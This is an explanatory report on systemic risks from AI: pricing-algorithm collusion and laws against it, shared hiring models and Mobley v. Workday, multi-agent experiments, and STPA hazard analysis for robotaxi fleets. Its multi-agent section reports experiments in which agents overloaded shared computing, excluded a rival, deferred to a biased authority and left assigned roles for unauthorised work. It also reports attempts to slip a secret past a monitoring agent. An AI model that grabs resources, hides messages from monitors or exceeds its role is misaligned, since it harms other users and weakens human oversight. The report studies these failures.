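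Renters had brought their own class actions against RealPage and about 50 large apartment owners and operators. *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (Strupp, 2026) reported that the court had approved settlements in October. Renters will be paid, but the settlements do not establish that the software was illegal. The defendants who settled deny wrongdoing, and according to the settlement website, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*, the court has not decided who is right.

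The settlements also leave room for the kind of collusion in the simulations. The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of North Carolina's *Final Judgment* (2026) against Greystar, another of the property managers, bans software that pools different owners' nonpublic data and any agreement with a competitor, even a tacit one, to use a particular product. Greystar may still use public data, which includes advertised rents. The programs in Calvano's and Fish's experiments received no information about their rivals except prices. Two landlords could therefore each build a program, feed it the rents on the other's website, and keep rents high without breaching terms like these. This would be harder than in the simulations, because landlords can offer discounts privately and a program can't retaliate against a price cut that isn't in its data.

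### State laws on pricing algorithms

New York's 2025 law covers only residential rents. It prohibits landlords from knowingly or recklessly setting rents based on recommendations from software that performs a "coordinating function", meaning that it collects information from two or more landlords, processes it and recommends rents or other lease terms. This definition nearly describes RealPage's product, and tenants do not have to prove that the landlords made a deal with each other. The definition is much harder to apply to a landlord whose program gathers advertised rents for that landlord's own use.

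New York has since turned to "surveillance pricing", in which a seller uses personal data to charge customers different prices for the same thing. Law360's *NY Bill To Ban Surveillance Pricing Heads To Gov.'s Desk* reported in June 2026 that a state bill to ban the practice was going to the governor, and New York City's council approved a ban in November. These measures would not affect two petrol stations that charge every driver the same high price.

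California's law applies to every industry and has been in force since 1 January 2026. It covers "common pricing algorithms", which Daily Journal's *AB 325 and SB 763* describes as technology that two or more people use to process a competitor's data and recommend or set prices. The California Legislature's *AB 325* prohibits using or distributing one as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade, and separately prohibits coercing another business into adopting the recommended price. The law firm Paul, Weiss notes that the law doesn't affect a company's own proprietary tool. According to an article on Mondaq, the law probably forbids little that was previously legal, because it still requires conspiracy or coercion.

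California's change to court procedure may matter more. A complaint under the state's antitrust law now need only show that a conspiracy is plausible, and according to the California Legislature's analysis, it need not include facts that tend to rule out independent action. A firm with a self-taught pricing program would plead independent action, so customers who suspect collusion now have a better chance of getting past that defence at the outset and obtaining the software for testing. To win, they must still prove an agreement.

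## Shared models and interacting AI agents

Employers who screen applicants with the same AI model can together harm an applicant without reacting to each other, because every copy of the model makes the same mistake. Two pricing programs, by contrast, must watch each other's prices to keep them high. AI agents that react to each other, by exchanging messages or competing for scarce resources, can cause harm in other ways.

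### Ten employers and one model

Suppose a qualified applicant applies to ten employers, and each employer's software wrongly rejects 20% of qualified applicants. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten reject the applicant is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. If all ten use the same model and it scores the application the same way each time, the chance is one in five. In between, it depends on how many different models the employers use:

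| Models among the ten employers | Chance that all ten wrongly reject the applicant |
|---|---|
| Ten, with independent errors | 1 in 9.8 million |
| Five, each used by two employers | 1 in 3,125 |
| Two, each used by five employers | 1 in 25 |
| One | 1 in 5 |

Each employer's error rate is 20% in every row, so neither an employer nor an auditor who checks employers one at a time would notice a difference between rows. Applicants also get an average of two wrong rejections in every row, but the rejections are distributed differently among them. With ten independent models, about nine in ten applicants get at least one wrong rejection and almost nobody gets ten. With one model, four in five applicants get none and the rest get ten.

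Researchers call this algorithmic monoculture, an idea Kleinberg and Raghavan formalised in 2021. According to *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), they showed that a shared scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker and still leave society worse off than noisier, independent judgements would.

*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani et al., 2022) examines the hypothesis that models with shared components, such as the same training data or foundation model, are more likely to produce the same outcomes. If this is right, ten employers could buy hiring systems from ten vendors and still all reject the same person, because the vendors had all built on one foundation model.

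### How often language models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested the hypothesis on more than 350 models. In one dataset, 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% that random guessing would produce. In a second dataset, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

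Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often, as the hypothesis predicts. But more accurate models made more similar mistakes even when their companies and architectures differed. Employers who each choose a leading model may therefore get much the same errors, even if they buy from different companies.

Kim and colleagues also had 20 language models rate real CVs against job descriptions. They used the ratings to simulate a job market in which each firm interviewed its top quarter of applicants for the same kind of job. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, only 0.3% of applicants (0.75²⁰) would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20% got none. If every firm used the same model, they would all interview the same quarter of applicants, and 75% would get none. Some applicants without interviews were presumably poor fits for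 the job, so these figures overstate wrongful exclusion.

Comparing models in pairs can also understate how often all of them fail together. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 competition mathematics problems. All 67 models answered 17 of the problems (5.2%) incorrectly, while a standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted about 2%. Seventeen problems are too few for a precise estimate, and an error in the answer key would also make every model appear wrong.

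Some of the agreement may arise because some questions are harder than others, just as two students who have never met will both tend to miss the hardest questions in an exam. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalysed the kind of data that Kim and colleagues had used, allowing for the difficulty of each question. In most cases the excess agreement shrank, and in some it became slightly negative.

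However, Jo and colleagues had to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers, so a mistake that all the models share looks the same as a hard question. When they analysed OpenAI's models alone, the errors seemed unrelated, but the correlation reappeared as they added other companies' models. They conclude that they cannot yet tell whether OpenAI's models have little in common or so much in common that the method misses it.

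Knowing which explanation is right does not help a rejected applicant, but it matters for choosing a remedy. A different model or a human recruiter could catch the mistake if it comes from a quirk the models share, but may well repeat it if the application is hard for anyone to judge.

### Mobley v. Workday

One American lawsuit resembles the example of the ten employers. In 2023, Derek Mobley sued Workday, which sells software that employers use to handle job applications. He alleged that its algorithm discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled (WSB-TV, *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings*, 2026). He says it blocked him from more than 100 jobs before the employers had considered him (Hale, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening*, 2026).

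In May 2025 the court preliminarily certified a collective action on the age claim, which lets other applicants join, and more than 15,000 have. In June 2026 a federal judge let claims under California law go ahead because Workday has its headquarters there (Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*). On 10 November 2026, Workday asked the court to break up the age collective and to refuse to certify wider classes, which it says could include millions of applicants. The court will hear both requests on 9 March 2027, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). The court has not decided whether the software discriminated against anyone.

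Workday argues in part that there was no monoculture. It says that more than 11,500 organisations use its software, but that two different companies built the three disputed features and trained them on different data, and that each customer decided whether to switch them on and how to configure them. It also says that, for most people who joined the collective, there is no evidence that the features scored them. If this is true, many applicants dealt with the same vendor but were not scored by the same model.

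Workday also points out, less persuasively, that applicants reported the same results, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. But most job applications end in one or the other, so the similarity is little evidence of whether the features changed anyone's chances.

Even if Mobley wins, the ruling would cover only some of the harm a shared model can do. The proposed classes allege discrimination by race, sex, age and disability. A model that rejected someone everywhere because of an unusual CV layout would shut that person out just as completely, but they would generally have no claim under discrimination law.

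### Experiments on groups of AI agents

The kind of AI agent now common in offices is a language model inside software that lets it plan a step, act through tools, observe the result and repeat. In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested small groups of these agents in 15 scenarios to see which failures come from their interaction. The researchers usually changed one condition at a time, such as a fee or a line in the instructions.

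#### Competition for scarce resources

In one scenario, five agents shared a server with 20 units of computing power per round, and each could request between 2 and 8 units. If the requests added up to more than 20, the server multiplied every request by (20 ÷ total)². Suppose each agent requests 4 units. The total is 20, so each gets what it requested. If one agent raises its request to 8, the total becomes 24. That agent gets 8 × (20 ÷ 24)², or about 5.6 units, while the other four get about 2.8 each. A single agent gets more by raising its request, but if all five request 8, each gets only 2.

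The agents overloaded the server under all three versions of their instructions. Telling them to put the shared limit ahead of their own task reduced the loss but did not eliminate it, even though they saw a report on the cuts after every round.

In another scenario, agents A, B and C each needed ten hours on a processor that was cheap for only 20 hours. An agent that finished a stage of its job could move one other agent to the front of the queue. When the move was free, A and C tended to promote each other, and both finished their jobs, but B did not. When it cost $80, A and C stopped cooperating once A had finished.

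Huang and colleagues call this monopolisation, but under the rules they set, the original queue would have produced less than the alliance did. The three first stages would have used 18 of the 20 cheap hours, and no agent could have afforded its second stage at the later price. The alliance completed two jobs instead of none, but B lost the payment for a first stage. Whether this was a failure depends on whether the designer wanted fairness or output. The agents' instructions were only to maximise their own profit.

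#### Drift towards the majority or an authority

To test the influence of a majority, the researchers gave ten agents a false news story to check. Seven searched popular outlets, where the story had spread widely, and three searched specialist sources, which carried the correction. Another agent read all the reports and gave a verdict. After five rounds, the verdict was wrong in six of ten runs.

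Following the majority can also correct a mistake. In a second test, a moderator had to choose between slowing a phone's processor and repairing the software bug that was making it overheat. Analysts who had read customer reviews favoured slowing the processor, and engineers favoured the repair. With seven analysts and three engineers, a moderator that initially favoured the repair switched to the wrong remedy in all four runs. With three analysts and seven engineers, a moderator that initially favoured the wrong remedy switched to the repair in three of four runs.

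An authority figure had an even stronger effect. Five agents handled a medical case in sequence. The second recommended the treatment that clinical guidelines support, and the third, playing a biased senior clinician, recommended a worse one. One of the last two agents was there to audit the plan. When these two agents' instructions did not mention the clinician's standing, the final plan followed the guidelines in all ten runs. When the instructions described the clinician as highly experienced, both agents gave way and the final plan used the worse treatment in all ten runs, even though the instructions also warned that authorities can be wrong.

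#### Rigid roles

Giving each agent a fixed role can remove a safeguard that the model has when it works alone. GPT-4o asked what the user meant when it received an ambiguous request directly, but as the first agent in a chain that booked travel or traded shares, it guessed in every run and passed its guess along. In another trading chain, the user's opening instruction was either to hold shares for a takeover that was not going to happen or never to sell them. As the news got worse, the agents changed course early in only one of 12 runs.

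Agents don't always stick to their roles, though. In a simulated warehouse, a packing agent lost points whenever it had nothing to pack, and it was free to do the job of the picking agent, which worked more slowly. Gemini 2.5 Flash left its role in nine of ten runs, while GPT-4o-mini never did. Huang and colleagues suggest that more capable models are more flexible about roles, which would make newer agents less likely to be too rigid but more likely to do unauthorised work.

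### Agents that cross organisational boundaries

Australia's industry department commissioned a framework for these risks from the Gradient Institute, a research organisation. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, define a risk factor as a condition that makes a failure more likely, and sort deployments by how much governance the agents have in common. Each setting adds risk factors to those of the one before:

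| Setting | Who sets the rules | Added risk factors | Who can act on them |
|---|---|---|---|
| One organisation runs every agent | That organisation | Unplanned group behaviour; errors that spread from agent to agent | The organisation |
| Several organisations share a platform or agreement | The members or the platform's operator | Conflicting incentives; agents that other members cannot inspect | Each organisation, and the shared body |
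| Agents meet on the open internet | No central authority; some voluntary standards | Agents whose identity nobody can verify; behaviour of whole populations of agents | Each organisation, and collective action |

Reid and colleagues argue that much of this resembles managing people, for which organisations already have tools such as limited permissions and audit trails. But some conditions are new. Agents can spread a failure faster than a person can step in. Their messages can drift into forms that people cannot read. An agent's identity may last only minutes, so the threat of dismissal or a lawsuit does not deter it. Because an organisation can run many copies of one agent, a single flaw can appear in all of them, so the problem of the ten employers can occur within one system.

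A deployer cannot apply some remedies when its agent interacts with agents that other organizations control. For example, a company whose agent trades on a shared marketplace cannot change the agents it trades with.

#### From the laboratory to real deployments

The experiments are better evidence of how groups of agents can fail than of how often they do. Most conditions had three to ten runs, and the models that Huang and colleagues name are well behind today's. The researchers also deliberately built difficult situations, such as the false story that seven of the ten agents were bound to find. Even so, some feared behaviour did not appear. In ten runs, two GPT-4o-mini agents never got a secret number past a third agent monitoring their messages.

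Most deployed agents also work in simpler arrangements. Reid and colleagues consulted companies in several industries and found that, as of mid-2026, few had deliberately built systems of coordinating agents. In customer-service systems, one agent often passes a query to a specialist agent along with the full original context, which makes the misunderstandings seen in the experiments unlikely. Coding tools, however, already split work among several agents, so the finding that agents in a chain stop asking questions is probably more relevant there.

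Self-driving cars are AI agents in the broad sense that Reid and colleagues use, so the San Francisco blackout, when some stopped robotaxis blocked others, is a documented incident of deployed agents obstructing each other. There is less evidence about language-model agents. Reid and colleagues acknowledge gaps in the research on how groups of them fail, and a list of known cases would not show how common such failures are, because records of agent incidents are scattered.

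### When different models help, and what they cost

Using different models is the obvious answer to shared mistakes, but it works only if their errors differ enough and each model is accurate enough. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, set out the arithmetic for two models. If their error rates are p₁ and p₂, the chance that both are wrong about the same case is

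p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

Here ρ is the correlation between the two models' errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the models always err together. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models and found average correlations of 0.36 for pairs from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. These averages come from one method of reading a model's verdict from its internal activity.

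If two employers each wrongly reject 20% of qualified applicants and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both will reject the same qualified applicant 9.8% of the time. If the second employer switches to a model that lowers the correlation to 0.26, this falls to 8.2%. But if the new model wrongly rejects 30% of qualified applicants, the figure is 10.8%, which is worse than before the switch. In the tests, pairing models from different families made little difference. Both models accepted the same false claim 8.9% of the time, compared with 9.8% for pairs from the same family. With another way of reading the models, mixed pairs did slightly worse.

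Larger groups run into the same limit. If k models have an average correlation of ρ, they carry about as much information as this number of independent ones:

k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) compared how nine models from seven families judged the relationship between pairs of sentences with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between judges was 0.39, which made their nine votes equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more judges at that correlation could raise this to only about 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member. On a second set of sentences, the panel was right 77.7% of the time and its best member 84.2%.

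In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten agents running the same model were worth about 1.4 independent forecasters. The group was right 67.6% of the time, give or take 5 points, compared with 70.2% for one agent alone. Chen found that a diverse group beats repeated answers from one model if the models are about equally good. But combining models rarely beat the single best one without a reliable way to tell which model to trust on a given question.

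These results apply to groups that have to produce one answer. But a job applicant needs only one employer to say yes, so even modest diversity among employers' models can help. In the simulation by Kim and colleagues, moving from one shared model to randomly chosen models would cut the share of applicants who get no interview from 75% to about 20%.

But more interviews do not create more jobs, so some applicants gain partly at the expense of others. When Kim and colleagues limited each firm to one hire, successful applicants got jobs they liked better under a single shared model, because they had more offers to choose from. Applying widely also helped less under a shared model. Sending 30 applications instead of one roughly doubled an applicant's chance of a job under a shared model, but multiplied it by about seven when firms chose at random.

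Among the arrangements that used language models, firms made the worst hires when they all used a single randomly chosen model. They made the best hires when they used the latest models, which were more accurate than a random selection but made more similar mistakes. An employer that gives up a more accurate model for the sake of diversity therefore makes worse hires, while the benefit goes mostly to applicants whom other employers would have rejected.

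## Finding hazards that component tests miss

Testing one car would not have revealed the queue in San Francisco, and auditing one employer would not reveal that every employer rejects the same applicant. Engineers have developed methods of looking for such harm before deployment. One of the best known is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which grew out of the work of the American safety engineer Nancy Leveson.

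### Accidents in which nothing fails

*STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes how rental cars once brought Washington State's ferries to a standstill. The rental company had installed an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved while its engine was off. Cars on the ferries moved with their engines off, so the device disabled them and nobody could drive them ashore. The ferries had to wait for enough tow trucks to arrive.

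Older methods of hazard analysis focus on failures. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers take the parts one at a time, ask how each could fail, and trace the effects upwards. In fault tree analysis, they start from an accident and work down to the failures that could cause it. An engineer using either method could easily have missed the problem on the ferries, because the device worked.

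STPA is based on a different model of accidents, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). In STAMP, accidents happen when nothing keeps a system within safe limits, whether or not a part has broken. For example, if every airline chose its own best schedule, too many planes might try to land at Heathrow at 5 pm, so air traffic control restricts all the airlines.

A controller can be a program, a person, a company or a regulator. It issues commands, called control actions, and receives feedback about their effects. It chooses its commands using a process model, its picture of the thing it controls. If that picture is wrong, the controller can issue a dangerous command even when it is working correctly.

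### STPA on a robotaxi fleet

An imaginary operator with 1,000 robotaxis and a remote assistance team can illustrate the four steps.

Analysts first list the losses they want to prevent. A loss is any outcome that a stakeholder finds unacceptable, so the fire department could add "people die because help arrives late" to a list that began with crashes. The analysts then name the hazards, which are states of the whole system that lead to a loss in the worst conditions. "Robotaxis stand in the path of emergency vehicles" is a hazard, while "a camera fails" is only a possible cause. Reversing the hazard gives a safety constraint that robotaxis must not stand in that path. A second constraint covers breaches of the first, for example by requiring the operator to clear any such car within two minutes.

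**Control structure.** Next, the analysts map who controls what, and what each controller can find out:

| Controller | Controls | Control actions | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | The operator | Grant permits, limit the fleet, suspend the service | The operator's reports |
| City dispatchers | Emergency crews and, in part, the operator | Send crews, tell the operator to clear a street | Radio calls from crews |
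| Operator's managers | The fleet and the remote assistance staff | Set staffing, suspend the service, close an area to the cars | Number of requests waiting |
| Remote assistance staff | One car at a time | Answer its request | The car's cameras |
| Driving system | The car | Steer, brake, accelerate | Sensors |

The map alone can reveal a weakness. For example, dispatchers may be the first to learn that a car is blocking a fire engine, but they can reach the car only by telephoning the operator. Leveson and Thomas distinguish control from the ability to get a response. A pilot who declares an emergency will get help from air traffic control but has no authority over it. By this distinction, dispatchers control the robotaxis only if the operator has to obey them.

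**Unsafe control actions.** A control action can be unsafe in four ways, and the analysts check each action for all four:

| Control action | Not given | Given, but unsafe | Badly timed | Wrong duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff tell a car it may cross a dark junction | The car stays in the lane as a fire engine approaches | The car pulls out in front of other traffic | The answer comes after ten minutes | Does not apply to a single message |
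| Managers suspend the service | Cars keep entering the blackout | Every car stops where it is | Most cars are already waiting for help | Service resumes while the signals are still dark |
| Dispatchers tell the operator to clear a street | Cars block the fire engine | The cars move onto another engine's route | The dispatcher is on hold | Cars return before the last engine has passed |
| Regulator limits the fleet | The fleet outgrows its staff | The limit is statewide, so all the cars can gather in one city | The limit comes after the fleet has grown | The limit expires too soon |

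**Loss scenarios.** Finally, the analysts ask why each unsafe action might occur. Managers might suspend the service too late because their screen shows the average wait over the whole day, which still looks short. Or their procedures might list crashes and software faults as grounds for suspension, but not a long queue. A correct command can also have the wrong effect. If the managers call every car back to its depot, the cars will cross more dark junctions on the way and send more requests.

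Each scenario suggests a requirement, such as showing managers the number of waiting cars minute by minute. Testing a single car wouldn't check any of these requirements, because they apply to the fleet and the people running it.

These scenarios are easy to find after the December 2025 blackout, but Koopman and Widen (2024) had already raised the possibility in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*. They discussed a line of robotaxis that had stopped in San Francisco, reportedly because a concert had overloaded the mobile phone network, and asked what would happen if a disaster such as an earthquake cut the power to traffic signals.

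### Whether STPA finds more hazards

STPA can miss hazards that FMEA, an older method, finds. In *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017) applied both methods to a system that warns a driver of a collision and then brakes. They found 21 hazards with FMEA and 22 with STPA. According to their hazard-by-hazard table, using only STPA would have missed eight of the 30 distinct hazards, and using only FMEA would have missed eleven. This independent comparison contradicts Leveson and Thomas's claim that STPA has found every scenario that older methods found, and many more, in all the evaluations comparing them.

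None of the eight that STPA missed came from interactions between components, and STPA gave more detailed causes. STPA also has less to add for a braking system with little human input than for a fleet with staff, dispatchers and a regulator. *A comparison of hazard analysis methods capability for safety requirements generation* covers systems made up of several interacting, software-heavy systems, and favors STPA over functional hazard analysis, another established method. The evidence supports using STPA alongside the older methods, not in place of them.

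Researchers have recently applied STPA to several kinds of AI system. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) uses it on a robot that assists with breast imaging, and *UniSTPA* (2025) adapts it to end-to-end driving systems, in which one learned model handles everything from perception to control. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) and *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) apply it to the risk that people lose control of advanced AI. One constraint in the latter is that safeguards must always match or exceed the deployed model's actual capabilities.

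The companies building the most advanced models do not appear to work this way. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) found that their published safety frameworks mention workshops and expert forecasts but describe no systematic method for identifying hazards. It also cites a pilot at Google, where two engineers worked part-time for five months on the reliability of a service. They found defects whose discovery at the outset "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". This judgement was made in hindsight, but the pilot suggests that the method need not take much staff time.

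The results of STPA depend heavily on who does the analysis. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) proposes a more formal procedure for the last step, partly because new practitioners may get stuck and reviewers need a way to spot missing scenarios. Even if the four kinds of unsafe action are a complete set, analysts can still overlook a situation in which one of them occurs. Analysts using STPA also consider the worst case and do not estimate how likely a scenario is, so a team with hundreds of scenarios needs another way to decide which to address first.

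### ISO 21448 and the unknown scenarios

The car industry's main hazard standard, ISO 26262, covers only hazards that arise when a vehicle malfunctions, as Burton and colleagues note. ISO 21448, published in 2022, adds hazards that arise from functional insufficiencies. These are gaps in the specification or limits of the technology, such as a radar's inability to detect a child behind a parked van. The insufficiency becomes hazardous when the car meets a triggering condition, in this case the child stepping out.

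The standard sorts driving scenarios by whether the developer knows about them and whether they are hazardous:

| | Hazardous | Not hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | A child steps out from behind a van | The car waits at a red light |
| **Unknown** | A bus bends in the middle and the car loses track of its rear half | An unfamiliar vehicle that the car handles correctly |

The bus example is a real case described by Koopman and Widen, in which a robotaxi followed the front half of an articulated bus and drove into the back half. Once a developer knows about such a scenario, it can redesign the car or narrow the operational design domain, the conditions in which the car is designed to work. Developers look for unknown scenarios through road testing, simulation and analysis. The German study *Identifikation auslösender Umstände von SOTIF-Gefährdungen durch systemtheoretische Prozessanalyse*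 (2024) uses System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to look for triggering conditions and describes it as one of many possible methods.

How well road testing works depends on whether the danger comes from a few common hazards or many rare ones. Suppose a car meets a dangerous surprise once every 10,000 miles, and the developer tests it for 10 million miles, fixing each kind of surprise as soon as it appears. If there are ten equally common kinds, each first appears after 100,000 miles on average, so the developer fixes them all early in the test. If there are 10,000 equally rare kinds, only about 950 appear during the test. After the developer fixes those, the car still meets a surprise about every 11,000 miles, instead of every 10,000.

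Koopman and Widen call the second situation a heavy tail. They object that ISO 21448 assumes the developer can reduce the risk to a reasonable level before release, which may be impossible if the tail is heavy. They prefer the approach of UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous vehicles that requires developers to keep measuring safety after release. They also note that ISO 21448 mostly concerns crashes caused by a vehicle's own behaviour, so a car can meet the standard and still block an ambulance.

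### Safety cases and fleet simulation

UL 4600 is built around the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. For the imaginary fleet, the main claim might be that robotaxis will not block emergency vehicles during a blackout. One supporting claim could be that the staff can answer every request in time, with response times from earlier, smaller outages as evidence. A reviewer could object that those outages affected only a few cars at once. Such gaps are easier to see in a good safety case than in a list of passed tests.

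A safety case covers only the claims that someone thought to include. Koopman and Widen observe that under UL 4600, whoever writes the safety case also defines what "safe" means, so an operator could write a sound one about crashes and leave out emergency vehicles. The usual definition of a safety case also limits the argument to a particular environment. In *Quick Look At Redefining Safety*, Koopman (2025) asks who or what takes over when an autonomous system leaves that environment, since it has no driver to do so.

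Simulation can test some of the claims in a safety case. In an agent-based simulation, each car follows its own rules on a map of the city, a limited staff answers the cars' requests, and stopped cars block the ones behind them. The developer can switch off the traffic lights and change the size of the fleet, which would be dangerous to try on real streets. Paz argues that such models are valuable for revealing unintended consequences rather than for prediction.

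The queue calculation for the San Francisco blackout shows why prediction is difficult. If cars request help at 10% of dark signals, 400 cars end up waiting, but at 5% no lasting queue forms. A developer with data only from small outages could easily misjudge the rate by that much. A simulation could show that the rate matters and is worth measuring, but it could not prove that the fleet would cope.

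### When the average improves and the risk moves

Even a correct forecast of total harm can hide a problem. Suppose driverless cars reduce a city's road injuries from 100 a year to 60:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians injured | 10 | 20 |
| Other people injured | 90 | 40 |
| Total | 100 | 60 |

Forty fewer people are hurt, which is a strong argument for the cars. But pedestrians, many of whom may never ride in one, are now twice as likely to be injured. Koopman and Widen give a starker example, in which total road deaths halve while pedestrian deaths double. They argue that safety should mean meeting several constraints, only one of which is low total risk. One of their criteria in a separate paper is that a developer must limit the transfer of risk onto vulnerable groups. They accept that such constraints could reduce the overall benefit. A strict rule could keep a city at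 100 injuries when 60 was possible.

The published figures for Waymo do not show such a shift. Waymo reports about 271 million driverless miles in five metropolitan areas up to June 2026. Over that distance, its cars had 55 fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than average human drivers would have had, regardless of fault. This 95% reduction implies about three crashes instead of 58. Crashes with any injury were 82% lower. In an earlier analysis of 56.7 million miles, Waymo reported 92% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians, 82% fewer involving cyclists and 82% fewer involving motorcyclists. With data up to March 2026, the reduction for pedestrians was 93%, according to Quartz (2026).

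Those are the company's own comparisons, but outside evidence supports them. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, studied about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. It found that Waymo had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers in the same places and years, though Waymo's rate was higher in Austin (reported in Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026)). Modern safety equipment does not explain most of the difference. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites an analysis of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles that found Waymo had 90% fewer injury claims than drivers of the latest cars.

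Driverless cars have an advantage in injuries partly because they often carry no passengers. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) found that about half of the driverless cars that crashed were empty. In the crashes it compared, somebody was hurt in 28% of those involving driverless cars and 66% of those involving human drivers, but the driverless figure rose to 44% when the car carried a passenger. Empty cars accounted for about 42% of the gap. They do spare people from injury, but that reduction doesn't measure how well the cars drive. Analysts cited by Quartz also note that the cars operate only on city roads that the company has already mapped.

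The number of crashes can also rise while the crash rate falls. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) estimates that incidents involving autonomous vehicles in the United States fell from 9.4 to 5.4 per million miles between 2024 and 2025. The distance driven grew about 3.3-fold, so the number of incidents nearly doubled. Total harm on the roads could still have fallen if the trips replaced human driving. But Koopman and Widen warn that it could rise if robotaxis attract passengers from public transport, which is much safer than cars.

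Crash statistics also leave out obstruction, which can affect some parts of a city more than others. By August 2023, San Francisco's fire department had reported 74 incidents of robotaxis interfering with its work, though nobody had definitively shown that any of them harmed a person. Koopman and Widen note that 11 were in or near the Tenderloin, a small and disadvantaged district. The Tenderloin is also one of the busiest areas for emergency calls, which probably explains part of the concentration but also makes a blocked street there more likely to delay help.

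### Systems that belong to other firms

Each of these analyses requires someone to decide where the system ends. Leveson and Thomas recommend including the parts over which the designers have some control. This sensibly excludes things like the weather, but it also excludes a competitor's robotaxis. Two operators could each plan to send their stranded cars to the same side street, and neither would discover the conflict by analysing its own fleet. A supplier of pricing software has the same problem, because it cannot inspect the rival program to which its own will react.

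Koopman and Widen think vehicle developers usually lack the resources to analyse every hazard at the level of the whole street. They suggest giving the cars simple rules instead, such as avoiding a road where another robotaxi is already stuck. A regulator with authority over every operator could include all their fleets in one analysis, but it would need to know how many cars and remote staff each operator has and how often the cars request help. Waymo, for example, has not disclosed all of this information.

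## Writing and enforcing an operating envelope

After an analysis reveals a hazard, someone has to turn the finding into a limit that operators must keep. An operating envelope is the full set of conditions and limits within which a regulator or customer accepts a deployment, including limits on the fleet as a whole. Rules for driverless cars mostly start from the narrower operational design domain, which describes the conditions one car's driving system can handle.

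### What the operational design domain leaves out

SAE's J3016 defines the operational design domain by conditions such as place, time of day, weather and type of road. ISO 34503, published in 2023, gives developers a common way to describe these conditions. It sorts them into scenery (such as junctions and lane markings), environmental conditions (such as rain, light and wireless connectivity) and dynamic elements (traffic and the car's own speed). A simple domain might be "city streets with limits up to 35 mph, by day or night, in no more than moderate rain".

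A car can check most of these conditions with its own sensors and map, so a developer can enforce them in software. But they all concern the surroundings of a single car. Waymo designs its cars to handle dark signals, so each car that entered the San Francisco blackout was presumably inside its domain. The domain did not cover how many other cars were requesting help from the same staff, how many staff were on duty, or where another operator's cars were heading. Traffic density is the closest condition to these, but staff can have a long queue of requests even when the road around a car is nearly empty.

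California's rules have the same gap. *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires a company to get approval from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) for seven kinds of change, including new areas, new types of road, longer hours and a top speed more than 15 mph higher. A larger fleet is not on the list, so a company could expand from 800 cars to 8,000 on the same streets without amending its permit. The company must also tell local authorities where, when and in what conditions its cars will drive, but not how many.

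### When every unit conforms and the total is too much

Suppose n units share a resource with capacity C, and each unit's specification lets it use up to u at a time. If every unit conforms, the most they can use together is n × u. Conformance by all of them therefore guarantees that the resource will be enough only if

n × u ≤ C

If a fleet has 100 remote assistance agents and each car can occupy one, then C = 100 and u = 1, so a fleet of 100 cars can never run out of agents. In a fleet of 150, up to 50 cars may have to wait even though none has exceeded its limit. On the street with the car chargers, the transformer carries 400 kilowatts and each charger draws 7, so the same calculation allows 57 chargers.

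A fleet that fails this test can still run for years without trouble. If each of the 150 cars needed an agent half the time, independently of the others, the chance that more than 100 needed one at a given moment would be about 1 in 76,000. But if a blackout makes all 150 need one at once, there will be a shortage. C also has to be the capacity available during the emergency. If the same blackout keeps 30 agents from logging on, C falls to 70, and even a fleet of 100 is too large.

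An operator can satisfy the inequality in several ways, and different people bear the cost of each:

| Remedy | In the example | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Cap n | Run 100 cars | The operator, riders who can't get a car, and new operators if existing fleets hold all the places |
| Cut u | Improve the software until two agents can serve three cars | The developer, and other road users if the cars needed the help |
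| Add a coordinator | Run 150 cars, but let only 100 into the blackout at once | Whoever runs the coordinator, and passengers whose cars wait at the kerb |
| Raise C | Employ 150 agents | The operator, and riders through higher fares |

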